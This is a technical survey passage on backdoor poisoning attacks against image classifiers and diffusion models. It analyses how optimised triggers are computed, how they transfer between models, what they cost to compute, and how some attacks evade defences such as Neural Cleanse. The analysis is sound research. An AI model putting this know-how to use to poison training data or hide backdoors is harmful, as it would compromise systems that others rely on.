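If a trigger computed on a surrogate fails on the victim's test images, it may have overfitted to the images it was fitted on, to the surrogate, or to both. Separating these causes requires testing the trigger on both fitted and new images, with each set run through both the surrogate and the victim's model. Most papers report only the hardest of these four tests, new images on the victim's model. A high success rate there is good evidence that the trigger generalises to new images and to the victim's model, but a low one does not show which kind of overfitting caused the failure.

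The high success rates suggest that poor transfer between architectures is not a general weakness of optimised triggers. Yu and colleagues tested the same triggers on three victim architectures that they had not used to make them, and the triggers succeeded 93%, 91% and 90% of the time. Zeng and colleagues found that the best surrogate for Narcissus did not always share the victim's architecture. Against an EfficientNet victim, triggers made with an EfficientNet surrogate succeeded 87.82% of the time, while those made with a ResNet-18 surrogate succeeded 99.97% of the time. Triggers made with GoogLeNet, which had the highest test accuracy of the three surrogates, succeeded at least 99.5% of the time on every victim. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a surrogate's accuracy matters more than its similarity to the victim, although three architectures are a small sample for that conclusion.

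### A different trigger at test time

In all these tests the attacker uses the trigger he planted, perhaps at a different strength. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a backdoor planted with one pattern can also be activated by patterns that never appeared in training. This attack comes close to the unusual combination described at the start, in which the attacker uses one shared perturbation in training and computes others for test time.

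The attacker first computes a single training trigger, which the paper calls the anchor, on a surrogate model. He adds it to a small share of the training images and relabels those images as the target class. He then generates variants by moving the anchor a limited distance within a chosen subspace (a small set of permitted directions), and keeps those to which the surrogate responds in nearly the same way as to the anchor. The victim's training does not use the variants.

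The paper gives a condition under which a variant should work. Let $\mu$ be the average of the model's internal features over images that carry the anchor. At $\mu$, the target class leads the next-best class by a score of $\gamma$. If each class score can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance in feature space, then moving a distance $d$ away from $\mu$ reduces the lead by at most $2Ld$. The target class therefore still wins as long as

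$$d < \frac{\gamma}{2L} .$$

Suppose that a variant's average features lie at distance $a$ from $\mu$, and that all but a share $\delta$ of the images carrying the variant have features within distance $r$ of this average. If $a + r$ is below the limit, the variant succeeds on at least a share $1-\delta$ of images. The attacker cannot check this on the victim's model, so he must assume that distances in the surrogate resemble those in the victim's model. Feng and colleagues also do not estimate $L$ for the surrogate, so the condition guides the design but does not predict a particular success rate.

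On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images poisoned and a ResNet-18 as the victim, the anchor succeeded 99.5% of the time and the unseen variants 97.1%. Across 25 combinations of five datasets and five architectures, the variants' average success rate at the same poisoning rate was between 92.9% and 99.9%, and never more than 3.5 percentage points below the anchor's. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, it was still at least 90% in every combination.

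These variants were not an arbitrary selection. Another experiment compared several ways of choosing them:

| Variants used at test time | Success rate |
|---|---|
| From a trained generator that keeps features close to the anchor's | 97.1% |
| Random within the subspace, then screened by their features | 93.5% |
| Random within the subspace, without screening | 75.0% |
| Outside the subspace | 10.1% |

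The subspace accounts for most of the effect, and selecting variants by their features adds about 20 points. The backdoor therefore responds to patterns close to the planted one, not to faint perturbations in general. Feng and colleagues describe the 10.1% as close to chance, but an accurate classifier would assign well under 1% of non-target images to the target class by chance. The figure looks more like a count that included images from the target class, which makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, although their definition excludes them.

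*Lilith* also tested older attacks with triggers that had not appeared in training, under the same limits on how far the trigger could change. Most worked well with the original trigger but lost more effectiveness with new triggers than *Lilith*'s own attack did. If the new triggers for the older attacks did not go through the same screening, part of this difference comes from the choice of triggers. The experiments also used false labels and fairly strong triggers, which changed a pixel value by up to 27 levels on average, so the result may not carry over to a clean-label attack with a budget of 16/255.

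### Trigger strength at test time

Success rates on unseen images are very sensitive to how strong a trigger the attacker may use at test time, and papers set different limits. Yu and colleagues tried to remove this difference. They reran seven clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, which is 1% of the training set and a tenth of the target class, and applied one perturbation budget to both the training images and the test trigger. They also ran each attack at the strengths its designers had intended. These are the results for a ResNet-18 victim:

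| Attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | Original strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-Consistent (Turner and colleagues) | 12% | 22% | 80% | 96% |
| Hidden Trigger (Saha and colleagues) | 26% | 75% | 99% | 95% |
| Sleeper Agent (Souri and colleagues) | 29% | 70% | 99% | 71% |
| Narcissus (Zeng and colleagues) | 16% | 50% | 92% | 92% |
| New attack (Yu and colleagues) | 33% | 93% | 99% | 93% |

Narcissus's success rate on new images falls from 92% to 50% mostly because the attacker can no longer triple the pattern at test time. The original training budget was already 16/255, so the common limit changes only the test. The 50% is close to the 51% that an ordinary universal perturbation reached as the trigger in the same setup.

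The result for Sleeper Agent is less certain because the paper gives two different figures for ResNet-18. Its main comparison gives 61% at 16/255, ten points lower than in the original setting. The detailed results in the appendix, used in the table above, give 70% for ResNet-18 and 61% for a different victim, VGG16. One of the two tables must be wrong, and the common limit may have barely lowered Sleeper Agent's result.

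The same budget did not make the triggers comparable in other respects. Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent use a visible patch that cannot fit within 16/255. Yu and colleagues replaced it with a faint perturbation $t$ over the whole image that has a similar effect on a feature extractor $F$:

$$\min_{\|t\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left\| F(x + t) - F(x + p) \right\| ,$$

where $p$ is the change made by the original patch. The solution depends on the image $x$. If they solved this problem separately for each test image, as the formula implies, the patch was no longer a shared trigger. Each test image received a new perturbation made for it, while Narcissus had to use one pattern for all of them.

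Their own attack also computes a new trigger for every test image. It fills a corner with noise that is similar across images, and the rest of the image with noise that pushes that image away from its correct class. Its 93% is therefore evidence that a per-image trigger can activate a backdoor on new images within a tight budget, but not that a perturbation fitted to some images works on others. They compared attacks by what each achieves within a given limit, as an attacker might.

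The counting also differs from the definition used so far. Yu and colleagues explain that a failed attack still scores about 10% on CIFAR-10, because a tenth of the test images belong to the target class anyway. Their 50% for Narcissus therefore corresponds to about 44% of the images from other classes, if all the target-class images kept their label:

$$\frac{0.50 - 0.10}{0.90} \approx 0.44 .$$

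Their version of Narcissus may also be weaker than the original. At its intended strengths it reached 92% with 500 poisoned images, whereas Zeng and colleagues reported 97.36% with only 25. The gap is much larger on Tiny-ImageNet. Yu and colleagues used 100 of its classes and poisoned 0.8% of the training images, which is about 80% of the target class if the classes are equal in size. With both budgets at 16/255, Narcissus succeeded 2% of the time, when a failed attack would score 1% by the same measure. Zeng and colleagues had reported 85.81% after poisoning a tenth of the target class. The weaker test trigger must explain part of the gap, but the surrogate and victim architectures also differed, and on CIFAR-10 the same restriction had only halved the attack's success rate.

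A model can learn a trigger and still show a low success rate at a small budget. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues gave their poisoned models the triggers alone, with no photograph underneath. With a budget of 8/255 and 300 poisoned images, the ResNet-18 assigned 80% of these bare triggers to the target class, but only 14% of test photographs with the same kind of trigger added. The model had learned the pattern, but the features of the photograph usually outweighed it. With a budget of 16/255, the rates were 99% for bare triggers and 86% for photographs with triggers. Tripling a trigger at test time, as in Narcissus, can therefore work by giving a pattern the model already knows more weight against the rest of the image.

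### The same trigger on a clean model

A stronger trigger can also inflate the measured success rate. When the trigger is a universal perturbation, even a clean model would assign some of the triggered images to the target class, and the success rate counts these as backdoor successes.

Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, tested this for attacks on knowledge distillation, a way of compressing models in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". The attacker publishes a backdoored teacher and hopes that the backdoor will pass to any student trained from it. An earlier attack of this kind, ADBA, optimises a shared trigger together with the teacher and a surrogate student. Wang and Zhao divided each training set into two halves, one for the attacker and one for the victim, and measured success on separate validation images. They then added the same triggers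 to images and gave them to clean teachers, with these results for a ResNet-34:

| Dataset and attack | Success on clean teacher | Success on backdoored teacher | Backdoored teacher's accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ADBA | 94.41% | 97.64% | 73.75% |
| CIFAR-10, BackWeak | 4.89% | 99.97% | 87.97% |
| ImageNet-50, ADBA | 1.18% | 90.09% | 27.34% |
| ImageNet-50, BackWeak | 5.76% | 99.92% | 71.72% |

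On CIFAR-10, ADBA's trigger had a success rate of 97.64%, but it succeeded almost as often on a teacher with no backdoor, so the rate alone doesn't show that the backdoor is powerful. The trigger also worked about as well on students of the clean teacher as on students of the backdoored one, and in six of nine tests it worked better. With one type of student, the rates were 95.64% for the clean teacher's student and 91.62% for the backdoored teacher's.

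Wang and Zhao designed their own attack, BackWeak, to avoid this problem. They optimise a shared pattern towards the target class, but only while its success rate on a clean model stays below a fixed ceiling. A second loss penalises the pattern when it causes confident mistakes. They call the result a weak trigger, meaning one that raises a clean model's rate of choosing the target class by no more than a small margin, such as 10 percentage points. They plant it by fine-tuning a clean teacher model on poisoned images at about a hundredth of the normal learning rate, with the last layer frozen. On CIFAR-10, the trigger succeeded on 89% to 99.9% of images in eight of nine tests on student models, and on 60.77% in the ninth.

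An optimised shared trigger can therefore have almost no effect on a clean model and still work on nearly all new images once the backdoor is in place. However, BackWeak requires control of the teacher's training, so it does not show that poisoned images alone could achieve this with such a weak trigger.

On ImageNet-50, a set of 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, the ADBA trigger hardly ever worked on a clean teacher, so its success on the backdoored teacher cannot come from an ordinary universal perturbation. However, the backdoored teacher's accuracy fell from 74.09% to 27.34%, and adding the trigger raised the probability of the target class by only 17.63 percentage points, compared with 94.81 for BackWeak. The increase was probably small because the damaged teacher already favoured the target class on images without the trigger. ADBA was also designed for an attacker and victim who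 share a dataset, so splitting the dataset into two halves may have made it look worse than it would in its intended setting.

A sound measurement therefore needs two comparisons. The essential one adds exactly the same trigger, at the same test-time strength, to the same images and gives them to a clean model with the victim's architecture and training recipe. If $A$ stands for the attack success rate, the backdoor's contribution is roughly

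$$A_{\text{poisoned model}} - A_{\text{clean model}} ,$$

which is 3.2 points for ADBA on CIFAR-10 and 95.1 for BackWeak. The other comparison is the share of untriggered images from other classes that the poisoned model assigns to the target class. This exposes a model that gives the target answer to almost everything.

Some of the attacks described earlier pass the first test. The noise triggers for vision-language models hardly ever worked on a clean model, and *Silent Killer* included a clean-model baseline. For Narcissus, Zeng and colleagues list a success rate of 0.44% on a clean CIFAR-10 model, but they do not say whether the images carried the trigger. An estimate suggests that they did not. The clean model misclassified 377 of the 9,000 test images that were not birds. If these errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 42 images, or 0.47%, would have been labelled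 "bird". Ordinary errors would therefore produce a rate close to 0.44%, and the effect of the tripled pattern on a clean model is still unknown. The phone-screen test also lacks a clean-model measurement, since each trigger was shown only to the model poisoned with it.

The question also matters for *Lilith*. Feng and colleagues choose the anchor so that the surrogate places images carrying it well inside the target class. If the surrogate is an ordinary clean model, the anchor is a universal perturbation by design, and its variants may be too. Their main results do not include tests of the same triggers on a clean model. They do show that the variants' success on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 rose from 92.8% to 100% as the poisoning rate rose from 0.5% to 5%. An effect also present in clean models would not depend on the poisoning rate, so the poison accounts for at least that seven-point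 rise.

Other attacks have the same ambiguity. Wang and Zhao list several that use universal perturbations as triggers, including two on image generators, I2I and UIBDiffusion, and others that use similar patterns without describing them as such. They consider it debatable whether this second group are backdoor attacks at all. SCAR, another distillation attack, is supposed to keep the backdoor dormant in the teacher and active only in the student. Wang and Zhao suspect that its trigger is a universal perturbation that the teacher has merely been trained to resist. Consistent with this suspicion, SCAR's designers had already found that the attack failed completely when they replaced the optimised trigger with a simple patch.

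A poisoned model may have a backdoor even if the trigger also has a high success rate on clean models. When a trigger fools a clean model 94% of the time, poisoning can raise the success rate by at most six percentage points, however well the poisoned model has learned the trigger. To check for a backdoor, a tester would have to weaken the trigger until it no longer fools clean models, then test whether it still fools the poisoned model.

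## What the optimisation costs

At test time, a shared trigger takes less computation only than attacks that optimise a new trigger for every test image, as Yu and colleagues' attack does. A common argument for shared triggers is that they save computation because the attacker computes one pattern and reuses it on every image, but attackers also compute per-sample training perturbations only once. In the attacks by Turner, Saha, Souri and their colleagues, the test trigger is a fixed patch that takes no computation to apply. Whether a shared trigger also takes less computation to prepare depends on how many images and steps the optimisation uses.

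### Counting gradient computations

A convenient unit is one gradient computation on one image, which means one forward pass through the model and one backward pass. For per-sample perturbations, the cost is

$$C_{\text{per-sample}} = M \times S \times R ,$$

where $M$ is the number of poisoned images, $S$ is the number of optimisation steps for each, and $R$ is the number of restarts (fresh attempts from different random starting points). For a shared trigger fitted on $N$ images in $P$ passes, it is

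$$C_{\text{shared}} = N \times P .$$

The second formula does not contain $M$, because adding a finished pattern to one more image costs almost nothing. The two costs are equal when

$$M = \frac{N P}{S R} .$$

The figures below are illustrative and do not describe any particular published attack. They assume a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 and no restarts.

| Task | Gradient computations |
|---|---|
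| Perturb 25 images separately, 250 steps each | 6,250 |
| Perturb 500 images separately, 250 steps each | 125,000 |
| Fit a shared trigger on 5,000 images in 50 passes | 250,000 |
| Train a surrogate on 50,000 images for 200 passes | 10,000,000 |

With these settings, optimising a shared trigger takes less compute than optimising separate perturbations only if the attacker poisons more than 1,000 images. With 25 poisoned images, the shared trigger takes forty times as much compute.

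The break-even point depends heavily on the settings. A trigger fitted on 400 images, the larger sample in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, would need 20,000 computations for 50 passes and would break even at 80 poisoned images. The break-even point for Narcissus may be much higher. Zeng and colleagues optimise its trigger for a thousand steps. If each step used all 5,000 target-class images of CIFAR-10, the total would be 5 million computations and the break-even point 20,000 poisoned images, four times as many as the target class contains. If each step used a batch of 128 images, the total would be 128,000 computations and the break-even point 512 poisoned images.

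The number of computations in published per-sample attacks falls within the range of the example. Turner and colleagues run 100 steps on each of 75 poisoned images, for a total of 7,500 computations. Sleeper Agent, by Souri and colleagues, runs 250 steps on 500 images, for a total of 125,000, although each step requires more computation than an ordinary one.

Comparing how much optimisation the attacks require at the same number of poisoned images can mislead, because they need different numbers. Narcissus reached a 97% attack success rate on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisoned images, whereas Sleeper Agent reached 85% with 500, and only for images from a single source class. Even allowing for this difference, the count for the Narcissus trigger is at best about the same as for Sleeper Agent's perturbations, so its clearer advantage is that it needs fewer poisoned images.

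Computation at test time can exceed all of this. An attacker who optimised a new trigger for each of 10,000 test images, using 250 steps per image, would need another 2.5 million gradient computations. A trained generator would need 10,000 forward passes and no gradients, and a shared trigger would only have to be added to each image.

### The surrogate usually costs more than the perturbation

Both kinds of optimisation normally need a surrogate model. In the example, training it takes 10 million computations, forty times as many as fitting the shared trigger. With the surrogate included, 25 separate perturbations take about 10.01 million computations and the shared trigger takes 10.25 million, a difference of 2.4%. The choice between them noticeably affects the total only if the attacker can download a suitable model or reuse an old one.

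Turner and colleagues use a surrogate trained to resist adversarial perturbations. The usual way to train such a model is to attack each batch of images before learning from it. With seven attack steps per batch, each image would need eight gradient computations instead of one, which would raise the example's total from 10 million to 80 million. Narcissus can reuse most of its surrogate for a new target class. Adapting the surrogate takes five passes over that class's images, or 25,000 gradient computations on CIFAR-10.

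Sleeper Agent retrains its surrogate four times while optimising the poison. If each retraining took as long as the first training in the example, the five training runs would need 50 million computations, compared with 125,000 steps on the poisoned images themselves. Retraining eight times would need 90 million and raise the success rate by about one percentage point. Using an ensemble of surrogates also adds computation, because it multiplies both the training and the work in each optimisation step.

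### Why some steps cost more than others

An ordinary adversarial step needs the gradient of a loss with respect to the pixels. Gradient matching, which aligns the training effect of the poisoned images with the effect the attacker wants, needs a gradient of a gradient. For each poisoned image, the attacker has to compute

$$\nabla_{\delta_i} \left[\, u \cdot \nabla_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}\left(F_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\right) \right] ,$$

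where $u$ is a direction in the space of the model's weights that would improve the match. The inner gradient comes from a backward pass, and finding out how it changes with the pixels takes another backward pass through the first. This typically costs a few times as much as an ordinary gradient and uses more memory. Even at three times the cost, Sleeper Agent's 125,000 steps would amount to 375,000 ordinary computations, still far less than training one surrogate.

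Gradient matching is itself a cheaper substitute for simulating the victim's training. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, simulate a small part of it. Their attack makes a model misclassify one chosen test image without any trigger, so it is not a backdoor attack in the sense used here, but it faces the same bilevel problem. In each update, the attacker takes two simulated training steps and then asks how the poisoned images $X_p$ should have differed:

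$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(X_p; \theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(X_p; \theta_1),$$

$$X_p \leftarrow X_p - \beta \nabla_{X_p} \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2).$$

The training loss also covers the clean images, which the notation leaves out. The last gradient is computed backwards through both simulated steps, which is called unrolling. Earlier attempts on deep networks unrolled 60 to 200 steps, and unrolling a whole training run would take about 100,000. Huang and colleagues argue that two are enough because the first few steps capture most of the gradient, while numerical errors build up over longer sequences. A short simulation also makes the poison less likely to overfit to a particular training run.

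It can still overfit to the surrogate. Huang and colleagues found that poisons made with a single network suited its weights at that moment in training and did not work on newly initialised networks. They therefore average over 24 surrogates, each at a different stage of training. By their count, this requires

$$2 \times 2 \times 60 \times 24 = 5{,}760$$

forward and backward passes per poisoned image, for two unrolled steps, the backward pass through them, 60 updates and 24 models. They consider this similar to the 12,000 passes reported for an earlier feature-collision attack, leaving aside the initial training of the surrogates. For 500 poisoned images, it comes to 2.88 million.

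That total also leaves out the surrogates' continued training. After every update, each of the 24 models trains for another pass over the dataset. Over 60 updates, this adds up to 1,440 passes. On CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that is 72 million computations, 25 times the count for the poisoned images. The same schedule on ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images, would take 1.8 billion. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) describes earlier attacks on networks trained from scratch as either limited to simplified settings or requiring too much computation for large datasets. Matching gradients avoids the unrolling, and *Witches' Brew* used it to poison networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet dataset.

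### Reported times

Few papers report how long their attacks take to prepare, and those that do measure different things:

| What the time covers | Time | Hardware | Surrogate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison: 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images | about 6 GPU-hours | a GPU from 2020 or earlier | included; about 5 hours with pretrained surrogates |
| IU: triggers for 1,000 ImageNet classes | 1 hour 44 minutes | NVIDIA H100 | not included; uses a ready-made model |
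| Six optimised clean-label attacks, timed by Yang and colleagues | generally 17 minutes to 28 hours | NVIDIA RTX 4090 | included |

The times in the first two rows can't be compared. MetaPoison takes six hours to make poison that controls a single test image, and another image would need new poison. The time for IU, by Lin and colleagues, covers a set of shared triggers that work on any image, at an average of about six seconds per class. Once their network is trained, it generates the patterns in 0.179 seconds. The two methods also ran on hardware made years apart, and only the MetaPoison figure includes training the surrogates.

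The third row is more useful because Yang and colleagues ran all six attacks on the same type of GPU and timed everything except the victim's training. Narcissus has a shared trigger, the Label-Consistent attack and Sleeper Agent perturb each poisoned image separately, and Hybrid and COMBAT optimise a trigger jointly with a generator or other components. The sixth is Yu and colleagues' attack. On the four datasets tested, the attacks generally took between about 17 minutes and 28 hours. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the Label-Consistent attack, Yu and colleagues' attack and COMBAT each took about 28 hours or more.

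Narcissus and Sleeper Agent were both faster than the Label-Consistent attack on the ImageNet subset, so these timings do not show that shared triggers as a group are quick to produce. The times also include surrogate training, so they cannot show how much of any difference comes from optimising the perturbation.

### Choosing which images to poison

The computation needed for per-sample perturbations is proportional to the number of poisoned images, so an attacker can save computation by making each poisoned image more effective and poisoning fewer. One way to do this is to poison images that are hard to classify. Wu and colleagues' selection method raised a plain patch's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 37% to 82%. Simpler methods raised it less. Choosing images with high loss or large gradients gave about 53%, and choosing those that a model had most often forgotten gave 71.74%.

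The gain was much larger for a faint trigger that slightly reduces the number of shades in the blue channel. It succeeded 1.37% of the time when the images to poison were chosen at random and 82.54% when they were chosen by the best selection method. The trigger and the number of poisoned images were the same, so the difference came entirely from the choice of images. Because these tests held the number of images fixed, they do not measure how many fewer would be enough for a given success rate.

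Selecting images also takes computation. Counting how often a model forgets each image requires a training run, about 10 million computations in the example, although an attacker who is already training a surrogate can count during that run. If a suitable pretrained model is available, the selection method of Nguyen and colleagues needs much less computation, with one forward pass for each target-class image, or 5,000 on CIFAR-10. Selection by gradient size, as in Sleeper Agent, needs one gradient computation for each of those images, which is little compared with 250 steps on each of 500 images.

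### Checkerboard

The Checkerboard attack of Yang and colleagues (May 2026) needs no surrogate model or optimisation. They timed it in the same tests as the six optimised attacks, and preparing the poisoned images took less than 0.1 seconds on every dataset. Its trigger is a chessboard pattern of single pixels, each slightly lighter or darker than in the original image.

To find the fixed change that stands out most from natural variation, let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of natural images, which records how much pixel values vary and how they vary together. Adding a pattern $v$ at strength $\alpha$ shifts the average image but leaves the covariance unchanged, if no pixel value reaches its limit. A standard measure of how well two groups can be separated, the Fisher discriminant ratio, then equals

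$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, v^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} v .$$

This is large when the pattern lies in directions in which natural images vary little. Estimating $\Sigma$ would require many images, so Yang and colleagues replace $\Sigma^{-1}$ with a simple model in which neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. They also require the pattern to change all three colour channels equally, so that it alters only brightness. If $v_i$ is the change at pixel $i$, between $-1$ and $1$, the quantity to maximise becomes

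$$\lambda \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} (v_i - v_j)^2 + \beta \sum_i v_i^2 ,$$

where $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. Each term in the first sum is at most 4, which it reaches when one neighbour is $1$ and the other $-1$. Each term in the second sum is at most 1. On a chessboard, every horizontal and vertical pair of neighbours has opposite values, so all the terms reach their maximum together. The answer is therefore the same for any positive $\lambda$ and $\beta$, and nobody has to search for it.

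The 95.72% success rate mentioned earlier, with 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, is for the first target class and a budget of 10/255 in both training and testing. The average over all ten classes was 93.04%. A single poisoned image gave a success rate of 74.41%. On a clean model, the same trigger succeeded at most 5.20% of the time, so most of the effect comes from the backdoor.

The derivation explains the result only in part, because it does not model how the victim's network learns. Yang and colleagues also computed patterns from the measured covariance of all 50,000 training images. The pattern restricted to brightness succeeded 93.48% of the time, while one free to change each colour separately succeeded 10.23% of the time. Removing the restriction cannot lower the best possible score on the separability measure, so the measure does not explain this drop. The restriction is evidently essential,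 but Yang and colleagues justify it by the structure of natural images rather than deriving it from the measure. Horizontal and vertical stripes have equal scores under the simple models of neighbouring pixels, but they succeeded 58.44% and 84.01% of the time respectively.

Yang and colleagues' comparison with optimised attacks may make Checkerboard look better than it is. In their CIFAR-10 test, Narcissus succeeded only 0.53% of the time, far below the rate that Zeng and colleagues reported. This is partly because Yang and colleagues used a smaller budget and did not triple the trigger's strength at test time. But even when they made the trigger 50% stronger, Narcissus succeeded only 0.97% of the time. Differences in the target class and the surrogate may also have contributed.

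Poisoning more images can partly make up for less computation, and vice versa. SIG, an older attack that adds a fixed wave pattern, is as fast as Checkerboard but succeeded only 0.36% of the time with 20 poisoned images. In a separate comparison with 500 poisoned images, it succeeded 92.5% of the time, close to the 93.1% of the much slower attack by Yu and colleagues, though the attacks had different perturbation budgets. An attacker who can poison hundreds of images may therefore gain little from optimisation.

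Checkerboard itself needs many more images on some tasks. On the ImageNet subset, it reached 83.76% with 520 poisoned images (40% of the target class) and 59.23% with 460. It also works less well on transformers. A small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images assigned the target class to 35.77% of triggered images, rising to 53.58% with 100 poisoned images.

### Spending on the trigger to save on training

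When the attacker also trains the backdoored model, optimising the trigger can reduce the total computation. *TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026) shows this for diffusion models. The attacker fine-tunes a model to produce a particular picture, such as a hat, whenever the starting noise contains the trigger, and then publishes the model.

Before the fine-tuning, the attacker looks for a trigger that already pushes the clean model towards the target picture $x^*$:

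$$\min_{v} \; \mathbb{E}_{t,n} \left\| a(t)\, x^* + b(t)\, n - M_\theta(n + v,\, t) \right\|_2^2 .$$

Here $n$ is random noise, and $M_\theta(n+v, t)$ is the partly denoised image the model has produced from the triggered noise by stage $t$. The first two terms together are the target picture with that stage's level of noise. The optimisation changes only the shared trigger $v$ and keeps the model's weights fixed. The model then has less to learn during fine-tuning.

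On CIFAR-10, optimising the *TooBad* trigger took about 5 minutes on an RTX A6000 Ada, and 50 passes of fine-tuning took roughly 2 hours on the same type of GPU, or 2.4 minutes per pass. With 5% of the data poisoned, the backdoor worked almost every time after three to five passes. Two earlier attacks needed 30 to 50 passes at twice the poisoning rate for comparable results. At that rate, *TooBad* takes 12 to 17 minutes, including the trigger optimisation, while fine-tuning alone takes 72 to 120 minutes for the earlier attacks.

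Truong and Le call the overhead of optimising the trigger negligible. It is small beside two hours of fine-tuning, but when three to five passes are enough, it makes up 29% to 41% of the total time. The optimisation uses only 1,600 noise samples (50 steps of 32), but judging by the reported times, each sample took about 65 times as long as a training image, presumably because the model has to run through many denoising stages for every sample. The number of steps or images is therefore a poor guide to computing time when the models work in different ways.

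The trigger also has to suit the kind of model under attack. With 10% of the data poisoned and 50 passes of fine-tuning, *TooBad* succeeded 99% of the time, and an earlier attack with a plain stop-sign trigger succeeded 96% of the time. UIBDiffusion, which computes a universal perturbation on an image classifier, succeeded 74% of the time. With 5% poisoned, the rates were 98%, 38% and 16% respectively. Optimising a trigger on the wrong kind of model gave worse results than not optimising it at all. *TooBad* also blends its trigger into the whole poisoned image instead of pasting a patch, so the optimisation may not account for all of its improvement over the stop sign.

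## Whether a shared trigger is easier to find

Concealment matters as well as cost in the choice between shared and per-image perturbations. The usual argument is that repeating one pattern in many images leaves a common trace that a defender can recover, and that giving each image its own pattern removes the trace. The steganographic attack uses a different trigger for every image partly for this reason. How far the argument holds depends on where the pattern repeats, because a defender can search either the training images or the finished model.

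### Averaging the training images

If an attacker adds a pattern $v$ to a share $r$ of the images in a class, the average image of that class changes from $\bar x$ to $\bar x + r v$. Averaging blurs the details of individual photographs but keeps the pattern, whereas unrelated perturbations mostly cancel out. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, state that a defender can recover a perturbation shared by a whole class by averaging, and should therefore be able to remove it easily. They give this as their reason for focusing on perturbations that differ from image to image.

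The owner of an "unlearnable" dataset perturbs every image so that models trained on it fail. In a backdoor attack, the fraction of images perturbed, $r$, is much smaller. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of roughly 60 levels, so the average of a class of 5,000 images has a random error of about $60/\sqrt{5000} \approx 0.85$ levels. A pattern of 16 levels on every image would shift the average by an easily visible 16 levels. If the pattern were on only 500 images, the shift would be 1.6 levels, and on the 25 images that Narcissus needs, it would be 0.08, about a tenth of the random error. Averaging would miss such a pattern unless the defender had already narrowed the search to a small group of suspicious images.

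Perturbations can also differ from image to image but follow a common rule. In the method of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, each pixel of the noise is a fixed weighted sum of the neighbouring pixels before it, starting from random values. The noise would largely cancel out if averaged across images, but a filter with the same weights outputs exactly zero everywhere on it. A three-layer network with hand-set weights can classify such noise perfectly.

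Per-image perturbations that plant a backdoor must share some regularity that the model can learn, though not necessarily one visible in the pixels. In earlier experiments, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images with different random noise added to each still reached about 90% accuracy on clean test images. When all the images in a class shared one random pattern, accuracy fell to about 10%, because the model learned the patterns instead of the photographs.

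### Searching the model for a trigger

Trigger inversion needs the trained model and some clean images, but no poisoned ones. The best-known version is Neural Cleanse, from 2019. The defender treats each class $t$ in turn as a possible target and solves

$$\min_{m,\,p} \; \sum_{x} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\theta\big((1-m)\odot x + m \odot p\big),\, t\right) + \lambda \|m\|_1 .$$

The pattern $p$ replaces part of the image, and the mask $m$ sets how much of each pixel it replaces, from 0 to 1. The last term keeps the mask small. The search has to change much of the image to make the model predict an ordinary class, but a few pixels may be enough for the target class of a backdoor. The defender therefore flags any class whose mask is unusually small. *Universal Soldier* (Xu, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023) uses a variant of this search. In one example, the recovered trigger had a size of 4.49 for the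 backdoored class and 53.76 on average for the others.

The inversion formula has one mask and one pattern for all the images, so it assumes that a single trigger works on every one of them. Averaging instead assumes that the attacker repeated a pattern in the training data. Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent keep their patch out of the training set, so averaging cannot find it, but inversion could in principle recover it from the model.

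Neural Cleanse did not reduce the success rate of Sleeper Agent in a comparison in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022). The attack succeeded 83.48% of the time without a defence and 85.11% with Neural Cleanse. One likely reason is that Sleeper Agent moves images from only one source class to the target, while Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that works on images of every class.

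### When the shared trigger is a universal perturbation

A shared trigger can also escape inversion because it covers the whole image. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, tested several defences on CIFAR-10 models with two kinds of dirty-label trigger, a square of 3 by 3 pixels and a universal adversarial perturbation. They used Neural Cleanse both to recover the trigger and to repair the model, with these results:

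| Model and trigger | Success rate, no defence | Success rate after Neural Cleanse | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, small square | 100% | 0.6% | 91.9% → 83.3% |
| ResNet-34, small square | 100% | 0.7% | 94.1% → 91.4% |
| VGG-19, universal perturbation | 100% | 100% | 89.9% → 48.0% |
| ResNet-34, universal perturbation | 100% | 100% | 93.9% → 73.3% |

With the universal perturbation, the repair damaged the model and left the backdoor fully working. Li and colleagues suggest that noise is much harder to reconstruct than a compact square, but they did not test this. The size penalty is another possible explanation. Under the formula above, changing a pixel by 16 levels needs a mask value of at least 16/255. Over the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, this adds up to at least 64, compared with 9 for a solid 3 by 3 square. When Xu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse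 on clean CIFAR-10 models, the recovered triggers averaged about 52 in size. A faint pattern over the whole image would therefore not look unusually small, even if the search found it exactly.

A much simpler defence, flipping each test image from left to right before classifying it, cut the success rate of the universal perturbation to 3.6% on one model and 0.7% on the other, and lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. It takes almost no time, whereas Neural Cleanse took roughly 8 hours on one architecture and 22 on the other. Flipping works because the model has learned the pattern in a fixed position, so it fails when the model has learned to respond to the trigger in varying positions. It also had no effect on the symmetrical four-corner trigger of Turner and colleagues, which looks the same after a flip.

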